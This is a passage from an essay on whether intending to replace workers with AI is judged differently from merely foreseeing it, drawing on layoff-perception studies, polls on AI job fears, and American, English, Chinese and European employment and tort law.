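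How a company treated its staff affected ratings much more than the cause of the layoffs did. When employees got four paid weeks to look for another post in the company, severance pay and help finding work elsewhere, the average rating was 2.35 in Canada and 2.03 in Silicon Valley. With two weeks' warning and nothing else, it was 0.88 and 1.05. The gap is about three times as large as any produced by changing the cause. In a small follow-up among train passengers, with 30 people in each group, severance pay seemed to matter more than early warning.

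In the American survey only, Charness and Levine also varied what happened to the chief executive's bonus. Layoffs rated 1.00 when the story didn't mention a bonus. The rating improved to 1.48 if he refused a bonus because of the layoffs, and worsened surprisingly little, to 0.90, if he received a record one.

In *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues (2025) compared reactions to layoffs caused by moving jobs abroad with reactions to layoffs for other reasons, including automation. They ran nine experiments with 5,568 participants and also examined comments in an online community and layoff announcements in the European Union. Consumers reacted more negatively to offshoring, especially when a domestic firm laid off workers in the consumers' own country. The researchers attribute this to people expecting firms to support members of their own society.

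An employer can save the same wages by offshoring jobs or by automating them, and either way it intends to stop paying the same workers. So if people condemn one more than the other, the difference can't come from whether ending the workers' pay is a means of saving money. Knowledge at Wharton's *Outsourcing vs. Offshoring* suggests that people see automation as inevitable, or at least excusable, and offshoring as a deliberate choice of profit over people. This may help explain why developers who announce that they want to replace workers attract so much anger, since they can no longer excuse the replacement as inevitable progress.

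### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to change only a developer's or employer's stated aim while keeping the job losses the same. Charness and Levine changed the cause of a layoff, and Granulo and colleagues changed who or what took over the work. In Knobe's stories, the chairman's attitude stays fixed and the outcome changes, which is the reverse of what this question requires.

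Such an experiment would be easy to design. Some participants would read about Hawthorn, which aims to end work, and others about Rowan, which aims to cure disease. Both groups would need to read about the same job losses and medical benefits, since otherwise Rowan would look better because of its results. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, such as 50% of one group condemning the release and 60% of the other.

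Researchers should ask participants separately whether the company may release the agent and how much blame its founders deserve. Thomson and Scanlon could accept that people blame Hawthorn's founders more, provided that people also say both companies may release their agents. McMahan would expect more people to object to Hawthorn's release itself. A third group of participants could read about founders who, like Knobe's chairman, say they don't care about the workers. If people judged those founders most harshly, that would suggest that contempt matters more to the public than aim.

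### "Stop Hiring Humans"

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is how people have reacted to actual companies, but those reactions are hard to interpret. After Mechanize's launch, critics objected to more than its goal. Tamay Besiroglu had also co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes data on AI trends, and many people who relied on it for neutral analysis now wondered whose interests it had been serving. One of the institute's directors posted sarcastically on X about getting a "comms crisis" as a birthday present.

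The worry about Epoch AI was about trust, and it would have been much the same if Besiroglu had left to start an arms company. Epoch's charts were no less accurate than before, and the institute itself had not set out to automate anything. But people who had shared information or given money, believing they were supporting independent research, could reasonably ask whether they had been helping a plan they would have opposed.

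Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, asked Mechanize's founders about ethics at their San Francisco event. He wrote afterward that their pitch lacked empathy for the people whose jobs they hoped to automate and showed little concern for whether society was ready. The first complaint is about attitude, which more sympathetic founders with the same goal could have avoided, and the second is about speed. Someone who agreed with both could still welcome full automation if it came in fifty years, with a generous safety net, from people who took the losses seriously.

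Artisan, which sells an AI agent that finds and emails potential customers, better shows what a stated aim can add. In late 2024 it put up billboards in San Francisco telling employers to "Stop Hiring Humans" and promising that its AI workers wouldn't complain about work-life balance. The advertisements caused an uproar, and the chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, said he had received death threats. Many other companies sold similar software with blander slogans, and hardly anyone outside the sales business had noticed them. Their effect on salespeople's jobs was presumably much the same as Artisan's, so the anger at Artisan must have been largely about its message.

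Carmichael-Jack first said that the billboards were meant to get attention and conceded that they were somewhat dystopian, as he said AI was. He later said that Artisan didn't really want companies to stop hiring people and that its goal was to automate work people dislike. The company was advertising for human staff at the time. If his later account is accurate, the public was condemning an aim that Artisan never had.

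But the billboards also mocked workers for wanting time off, so the uproar doesn't show that people objected to the aim of replacing workers. A developer that only wanted to avoid such an uproar could drop the mockery and leave the workers just as badly off.

Amazon had nearly the opposite problem in January 2026. It announced 16,000 job cuts, bringing the total since October to more than 30,000, and attributed them to reducing bureaucracy. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that the cuts raised fears about AI anyway. Rogelberg also described a suspicion that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made regardless. If the public forgives automation more readily than offshoring or bad management, a company has some reason to blame AI. In either case, people's beliefs about why a company cut jobs do not reliably match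 its stated reasons or its actual ones.

### What people are objecting to

Asking critics what would satisfy them can show what they object to. Someone who objects to the outcome should be content if the replaced workers found equally good jobs or kept their incomes. Someone who objects to the speed should object less if the same change took thirty years, and someone who objects to the companies should object less if a public body or the workers themselves owned the machines. Only someone who thinks it wrong to try to replace human workers at all would still object after all these changes.

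Polls rarely ask whether people judge intended replacement more harshly than foreseen replacement. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025 that Rogelberg cites, 71% of Americans feared permanent job loss from AI. People could have this fear whether they thought developers intended the job losses, merely foresaw them or failed to foresee them.

*What is Work For?* (October 2026) reports a more recent survey of American and British workers, which also did not address developers' aims. It found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to replace their own job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Earlier waves of automation had mainly threatened people doing routine manual work. Workers in both countries also expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves. The survey asked about the economy, politics and the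 country as a whole as well as jobs, so a person might be pessimistic about AI's effect on society while hardly thinking about employment.

Some workers say they have acted on their worries about AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. In it, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest workers, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. About 30% of those who admitted it gave fear for their jobs as the main reason.

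The employees counted as sabotaging AI included some who had deliberately produced poor work to make it look ineffective and some who had refused to use it. Others had used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, which doesn't seem like resistance to AI. Writer, one of the two firms behind the survey, sells AI to businesses and has an interest in presenting careless adoption as a problem. Even the employees who did sabotage AI were resisting their own employers, so their anger is weak evidence of what they think of a developer's goals.

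The best evidence that some people object on principle comes from a study quoted in *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The researchers analyzed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI were more moralized than those about vaccines or genetically modified food, with the sharpest rise within weeks of ChatGPT's launch. They also surveyed representative samples of Americans, and most of those who opposed AI said they would not change their view even if AI proved safe and beneficial.

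This can be reconciled with Friis and Riley's finding that support for automation nearly doubles when AI does the work better, because the studies asked different people different things. Friis and Riley averaged the general public's answers about particular occupations, while the moralization study looked at people who already opposed AI. Most opponents can be unwilling to change their minds while the public as a whole is flexible. The opponents' views were also consistent across art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions, and job loss is not why most people object to romantic chatbots. The opponents may object to AI itself, in which case they would judge Birch, who never aimed to replace anyone, no less harshly than Alder.

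## Does the law treat intended replacement differently?

Someone who judges Alder more harshly than Birch might expect a court to do the same. Some legal rules are purpose-based, meaning they depend on what a person was trying to bring about. Others are effect-based, meaning they depend on what happened or on what the person knew would happen. Both kinds apply to job loss, and lawmakers mostly wrote them with employers in mind, not software developers.

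### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The American rule closest to double effect comes from a dispute about civil service jobs. Massachusetts gave military veterans who passed an examination priority over all other applicants, whatever their scores. Helen Feeney, a state employee and non-veteran, repeatedly lost posts to men who had scored lower. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, and she argued that the preference denied women the equal protection of the laws. Weinzweig (1983), in *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause*, describes her case as the first sex discrimination case under that clause to depend directly on the impact of a law that did not mention sex.

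In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld Massachusetts's hiring preference for veterans by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that the legislature must have foreseen the effect on women. But it held that a discriminatory purpose means that lawmakers chose a course at least partly "because of" its adverse effects, "not merely 'in spite of'" them. In a footnote the majority added that when an effect is inevitable, a court may strongly suspect that lawmakers wanted it, but that suspicion is not proof. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, would have made the state prove that sex played no part in its choice.

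The ruling would not help Alder's clerks, because it protects people from unequal treatment by the government on grounds such as sex and race, and occupation is not one of those grounds. Suppose a state insurance office bought Alder's software to replace its clerks, most of whom were women. Proving that the office meant to replace clerks would not be enough. The women would have to show that it chose the software partly because women would lose their jobs. Federal employment statutes add a rule based on effects, which the Supreme Court recognized in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer whose practice disproportionately screens out a protected group may have to justify the practice as a business necessity, even if the employer meant no harm.

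A purpose-based rule can also forbid some dismissals meant to save money. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had dismissed a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension rights would have become permanent. The Supreme Court held that dismissing someone to avoid a pension is not in itself age discrimination, even though older workers are more likely to be close to qualifying, but noted that federal pension law separately forbids dismissing someone in order to prevent them from getting benefits. That provision probably does not apply if an insurer automates an office mainly to save wages and some clerks lose their pension rights as a result, but it does apply if the insurer picks clerks because their pensions are about to become permanent.

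### Knowing that a harm will follow

In American tort law, which governs compensation for civil wrongs, intent covers more than desired results. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes this law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Under the second Restatement of Torts (1965), a person intends a result if he desires it or believes it is substantially certain to follow from what he does.

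The usual illustration is *Garratt v. Dailey*. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a lawn chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit on it, and she fell and broke her hip. In 1955 the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether Brian had known she would try to sit where the chair had been. If he had, he was liable, even if he wished her no harm. The judge found that he had known.

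By that definition Birch intends to replace the clerks, since he has no doubt that insurers will let them go. The third Restatement, however, would not call workers' injuries intentional when a company puts up a tall building, even though the company can be sure that some workers will be injured. It would limit the definition to harm to a particular victim or a small class of people in one area. That might cover Birch if he installs the software at an insurer with twenty clerks, but it would not cover a laboratory that expects its next model to eliminate office jobs across the world.

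An intentional harm is not necessarily unlawful. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them at any time for any reason that a statute or contract does not forbid. The tort that best fits a developer's conduct is interference with another person's contracts or business prospects. Here too the Restatement counts interference as intentional if the person knows that it is substantially certain, but the person is liable only if the interference is also improper. Motive is one factor in deciding that, and it counts for little against someone whose interference is merely a by-product of pursuing an entirely different purpose. The distinction between Alder and Birch therefore matters in deciding whether the interference is improper. Alder would probably still win, because she has an ordinary commercial interest in selling the software and uses no fraud or threats.

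English judges draw the line differently. In *OBG v Allan* (2007), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Hoffmann held that a person intends a breach of contract if the breach is his end or his means, but not if it is only a foreseeable consequence. The doctrine of double effect draws almost the same distinction. In the same case, Lord Nicholls concluded that a defendant who cannot make his gain without causing the other side's loss intends the loss too. Fitzpatrick's account likewise implies that the retailer intends its staff to lose their pay. But the staff's claim would still fail in an English court if the retailer gave them proper notice, because nobody would have broken a contract or used unlawful means.

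### Ruining a rival, and ruining a barber

For well over a century, judges have usually allowed a business to aim at taking a competitor's trade. In the 1880s several shipping companies formed an association to control the tea trade from China and offered rebates to merchants who shipped only with them. When the Mogul Steamship Company sent ships to the river port of Hankow, the association sent ships to undercut it, until Mogul had to carry tea at a loss.

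In the Court of Appeal in 1889, Lord Justice Bowen accepted that the association had meant to damage Mogul. He reasoned that deliberately harming another person's trade requires a just cause, but that competition supplies one. Letting a man trade freely while forbidding him to attract business in ways that hurt other traders would, he said, be "a strange and impossible counsel of perfection". The House of Lords upheld the decision in *Mogul Steamship v McGregor, Gow* in December 1891, because the association's object was its own profit and its methods were lawful. Competition statutes now restrict such schemes by dominant firms, as in McWane's case, but they protect the market, so a clerk replaced by a cheaper machine cannot use them to challenge the replacement.

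A few years later, in *Allen v Flood* (1897), the House of Lords considered whether an outsider was liable for getting two workers let go. Flood and Taylor were shipwrights, hired by the day to repair the woodwork of a ship in London. An official of the boilermakers' union told their employer that the union's members would stop work unless the two men went, because they had once done ironwork for another firm. The employer let them go that day. The jury found that the official had acted maliciously, but a majority of the Lords held that he had done nothing unlawful, and that a bad motive could not make a lawful act unlawful. A developer that persuades an insurer to end its clerks' jobs lawfully is in much the same position, at least in England.

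American courts have been more willing to base liability on malice. Edward Tuttle had been the barber in the village of Howard Lake, Minnesota, for years when Cassius Buck, a wealthy banker, set up a rival shop and brought in barbers to run it. Tuttle alleged that Buck did this only to ruin him, not to make money. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that, if this was true, Tuttle had a claim. The court reasoned that a man is not competing if he opens a business regardless of loss, solely to drive out a competitor, and means to close it once he succeeds.

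Later courts have applied this idea sparingly. New York courts require what Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called "disinterested malevolence", so a defendant who also wanted to make a profit usually avoids liability. The founder who automates claims work to ruin the clerks who rejected his own claim would therefore probably not be liable in New York once he sold the software at a profit. Mechanize's founders are much further from liability, because their stated aim in replacing workers is to bring about growth and medical cures, which would work in their favor.

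### When an employer must bargain

A replaced clerk has better prospects against her employer, especially if she belongs to a union. In 1959 Fibreboard, a manufacturer, told the union at its plant in Emeryville, California, that it would contract out the maintenance work, and it dismissed the employees who had been doing it. The Supreme Court ruled in *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964) that the company should have bargained with the union first. The contractor's workers did the same work in the same plant, and the contractor had promised to save money by using fewer people and cutting benefits and overtime, matters on which the union might have offered its own deal.

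The Court looked at where the savings came from, somewhat as the plan-failure test does. But it did not treat the company's purpose as wrong, and an employer that bargains in good faith may go ahead without the union's agreement. In a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart said the duty to bargain does not cover decisions at the core of a business owner's control, such as investing in labor-saving machinery. An AI agent might count as such machinery. It could also resemble Fibreboard's contractor if the developer supplies it for a fee, it does the clerks' work unchanged, and it is cheaper because the employer needs fewer clerks. The Supreme Court has not decided which comparison is right.

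In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Court held that an employer need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons. Under the National Labor Relations Board's decision in *Dubuque Packing* (1991), a company that moves work to another plant can escape the duty to bargain by showing that labor costs were not a factor, or that the union could not have offered enough to change the decision. If the Board applied a similar test to AI, an insurer that bought Alder's software to save on wages would have to bargain over the purchase, and one that bought Birch's to catch fraud might not. Both would have to bargain over the effects, including severance and transfers. However, only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

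Purpose matters most when the employer is trying to weaken a union. In *Textile Workers v. Darlington* (1965), a company closed a mill in South Carolina after its workers voted to unionize. The Supreme Court held that an owner may shut his entire business out of spite toward a union, but may not close one part of it if he both intends to frighten employees elsewhere and could have foreseen that the closure would do so. By the same reasoning, an insurer could break the law by automating its one unionized office as a warning to the others, even if the software cost less than the workers.

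### Is a better machine a reason for dismissal?

In countries where an employer needs a good reason to dismiss anyone, courts have had to decide whether replacing a worker with AI is one. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in the "objective circumstances" on which it was based has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must give notice and severance pay, and may owe double the severance if the dismissal is unlawful.

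The best-known case concerns a technology worker in Hangzhou identified by the court only as Zhou. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company cited restructuring and reduced staffing needs when it terminated his contract, and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation. An arbitration panel ruled for Zhou. The company sued in a district court in August 2025, lost, and then lost its appeal. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court said in a statement of April 28, 2026, quoted in Fortune (2026), that the company had not shown downsizing, operating difficulties or anything else that made it impossible to continue the contract. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reported that legal scholars welcomed the ruling as a reassuring signal while China's leaders were pressing industry to adopt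 AI.

Other Chinese tribunals have reached similar results. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes an employee who won at arbitration after his employer abolished his navigation-products department and dismissed him in late 2024 under the same provision. In Guangzhou, the city's intermediate court ordered a company to pay a worker named Wei 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 Wei had received in severance. Judge Chen Shiyuan wrote that employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal technological updates onto employees", according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). She added that companies should offer other posts or training first.

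These courts asked whether something had happened to the company that made the job impossible to continue, not whether the company wanted to get rid of Zhou or Wei. Adopting AI did not count, because a company chooses to do it. An insurer that dismissed its clerks after buying Birch's software would have no better defense than one that had bought Alder's. The rulings do not guarantee anyone's job, because a company that saves enough by using AI can still dismiss workers and pay the higher compensation. Chinese courts are also not bound by one another's decisions in the way that English and American courts are.

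European courts disagree about how much an employer's reason for replacing a worker matters. In 2019 a labor court in Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands, heard the case of an office worker who was dismissed after a company serving a tourism group gave the worker's tasks to a software robot. The judge found the dismissal unfair, reasoning that a company could not treat automation as a technical ground for dismissal when it was only a way of cutting labor costs. This comes close to treating the employer's aim as a reason to rule against the company.

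Italy's highest ordinary court, the Court of Cassation, had taken nearly the opposite view in December 2016, in judgment 25201. An Italian employer may abolish a post to become more efficient or more profitable, without proving that it is in financial difficulty. But it must show that the reorganization is real and that it had no other suitable post for the worker. The Rome labor court applied the ordinary rules to AI in November 2025, when it upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer by a company that had financial problems and had begun to do part of her work with AI. Zhou's employer lost partly because it had no such problems, which the 2016 judgment does not require.

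### Works councils

Elected works councils give employees in much of Europe a say before anyone loses a job. A German employer must inform its council about planned AI systems and discuss their consequences with it. If a company with more than twenty employees plans a major change that could seriously harm its staff, it must also try to agree with the council on how to carry out the change. The council can usually insist on a social plan, which sets out compensation. Prospective harm to staff triggers these duties, whatever the employer's aim. In February 2025, a French court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of AI tools because the works council had not finished giving its opinion.

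German judges have turned a purpose-based rule into an effect-based one. The statute gives works councils a veto over technical devices "intended" to monitor employees. The Federal Labor Court has held since the 1970s that a device qualifies if it is capable of monitoring them, whatever the employer intends. Councils therefore don't have to prove an employer's private intention, but the rule also covers many harmless programs, since nearly all office software records who did what.

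### Notices and reports

American lawmakers have so far focused on finding out how many people AI replaces. Under laws known as WARN acts, an employer planning a large layoff must give advance notice, usually of 60 days. In March 2025 New York added a checkbox to its notice form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over roughly the next year, and none blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

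Nationally, by contrast, employers had cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, 21% of the total, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Giella (2026) reports both findings in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Employers may speak more freely to investors than to a labor department. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told her that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether the answer is mandatory.

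Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to tell its labor department whether layoffs are "related to" their use of AI or another technological change (Law and the Workplace, *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law*, 2026). California's Senate Bill 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, takes effect in July 2027. It applies to mass layoffs caused "in whole or in substantial part" by AI or other automation that replaces jobs, and it requires employers to list the job functions they will automate (CalMatters, *SB 951*, 2026). The bill leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*), so employers must disclose more, but replacing workers doesn't become more expensive.

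Newsom also signed Senate Bill 947, which is easy to confuse with that measure. It bars employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone based solely on software output, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The bill covers a manager who lets software choose whom to dismiss. An insurer that replaces all its clerks with software can still comply if a person makes the decision to dismiss them.

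In the US Congress, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* would require covered companies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off in cuts "substantially due to" replacement or automation by AI. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced the bill in November 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026. Neither version is law. Warner wanted a clear picture of which jobs are disappearing and where new ones are emerging, according to his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

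Suppose an insurer lays off 50 clerks, 30 because software now settles claims and 20 because the company is selling fewer policies. It should tick New York's box and report a connection in Connecticut. In California, 30 out of 50 is presumably a substantial part, but five out of 50 might not be. Under the federal bill it would have to report a number, probably 30. All four answers depend on what caused the layoffs, and would be the same whether the insurer had bought the software to save wages or to catch fraud.

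The figures are harder to produce in practice. If the insurer adopted the software because sales were falling, each of the 50 layoffs has two causes. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on AI and jobs introduced in the year to March 2026, all mainly about data or training. It also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

One New York bill would require companies to disclose their purpose in using AI. Under the AI Labor Information Act, companies with more than fifty employees, and all publicly traded ones, would have to estimate every year how many people they had displaced and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of AI. They would also have to describe "the objectives of the use of artificial intelligence", according to the text in Smith Moses' *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring*. The legislature passed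 the bill in June 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by early September, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that its supporters were urging her to. The penalties are for failing to report, so a company that gave "reduce payroll" as its objective would face no penalty and owe no compensation. Most companies will probably write "improve efficiency".

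### Taxes and bans

No general American law taxes or bans replacing workers. The one enacted federal law on Steptoe's selective *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (August 2026) is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. In 2017, South Korea cut its tax credit for investment in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. This only made a subsidy less generous, though newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. The cut was the same whether a company bought a robot to dismiss workers or to meet rising demand.

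A true purpose-based tax would be easy to avoid. If an insurer paid $10,000 in tax for every clerk it replaced with software bought for that purpose, its directors would record that they had bought the software to catch fraud. A tax on the number of clerks who leave is harder to avoid, but it would also fall on an insurer that was simply losing customers. Taxing the software instead would mean taxing tools that help clerks keep their jobs.

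Some laws ban AI from replacing workers in particular occupations. Since August 2025, Illinois has forbidden anyone to offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. State officials said the law protects both patients and therapists' jobs. In 2023, California legislators passed a bill that would have required a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, partly to protect drivers' livelihoods, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Both measures concern what the machine does without a person, whatever its developer intended, so a developer that wanted to assist therapists would still break the Illinois law if its product treated patients alone.

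### What unions have bargained for

Union contracts often go further than statutes. Hollywood's screenwriters ended a strike in September 2023 with a contract under which studios could not treat AI as a writer or its output as source material. A writer who revised an AI draft would therefore receive the pay and credit due for original work. Studios could still use AI, but they could no longer save money by paying writers less to revise its drafts. This removed much of the reason for replacing writers, without requiring them to prove what any studio intended.

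The actors' contract, ratified that December, required consent and payment for digital copies of a performer. It also covered synthetic performers, defined as digital characters that are "intended to create" the clear impression of a human actor and that succeed in doing so. A producer that wanted to use one in place of an actor had to notify the union and bargain over it. The definition combines purpose with effect, but the purpose concerns what audiences will believe, not the actor's job.

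Dockworkers have the longest experience of bargaining over automation. On the West Coast, the longshoremen's union agreed in 1960 to let employers mechanize in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. On the East and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association has refused full automation, and its current contract, which runs until September 2030, bars equipment that works without human involvement. Neither contract's terms depend on why a port wants the machines.

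Under American law, whether a union's work restrictions are legal can depend on the union's purpose. Shipping containers let a few people do work that had employed whole gangs, and the eastern longshoremen won a rule reserving for them the packing and unpacking of certain containers within fifty miles of a port. That took work away from truckers and warehouse staff inland. Federal law forbids unions to put pressure on one employer in order to affect another. In *NLRB v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1980 and 1985), the Supreme Court treated the longshoremen's purpose as decisive, and in the second decision it upheld their rules because they aimed to preserve their own work, not to control other employers. The harm to the inland workers, however severe, did not make the agreement unlawful, because it was a side effect of that aim.

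### Who can reach the developer?

Nearly every rule about layoffs applies to the employer. Alder has no clerks to bargain with and no layoff notice to file, and she did not sign the union's contract. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version of the California bill would have made a company that stopped hiring because of AI disclose who had developed, sold or leased the system, and "the justification for and purpose of" using it. That duty would still have fallen on the employer, and the enacted version doesn't require notice of hiring freezes.

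Developers can be liable when their software takes over part of the employer's own decision. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley, a rejected job applicant, sue Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. The judge dismissed his claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let his claim about the software's effects on protected groups proceed. Goldfarb told Giella that such claims do not relieve the employer of responsibility. Mobley's theory is of little use to someone whose job has been automated, because Alder's software settles claims and does not decide which clerks to lay off.

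Copyright law shows how a court might treat the developer's aim if the customers' conduct were unlawful. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court let Sony sell video recorders although it knew that some buyers would infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), it held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable because there was evidence that they had set out to promote infringement. They had courted former users of Napster, a service notorious for pirated music, and had built no filter. Even if the two products had been equally useful for piracy, the sellers' purposes would have distinguished the cases. Hawthorn and Rowan differ in the same way. But employers who replace their staff lawfully commit no legal wrong, so Hawthorn has not induced one.

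A mission statement could be useful evidence whenever purpose matters. American courts generally allow one side in a lawsuit to use the other side's own statements against it, so a founder's promise to automate all work would be admissible against the company on a question such as malice or fraud. A judge might still give the promise little weight if it had no clear connection with the decision at issue. It would be much weaker evidence about an insurer that bought the product, since the insurer never made the promise. If the insurer claimed that labor costs had played no part in its purchase, its own budget showing the clerks' salaries removed for the next year would be far more damaging.

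A developer's stated aim would matter most in a case of deception. If researchers told a retailer's support staff that they were building a tool for them, while their company promised investors that the tool would replace those same people, the staff might be able to sue for fraud. They would have to show that they had relied on the assurance and lost something by it. English courts settled long ago that a person can lie about an intention. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), company directors said they were borrowing money to expand the business when they really meant to pay off pressing debts. Lord Justice Bowen, who four years later excused the shipowners for meaning to damage Mogul, remarked that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion" and held the directors liable.
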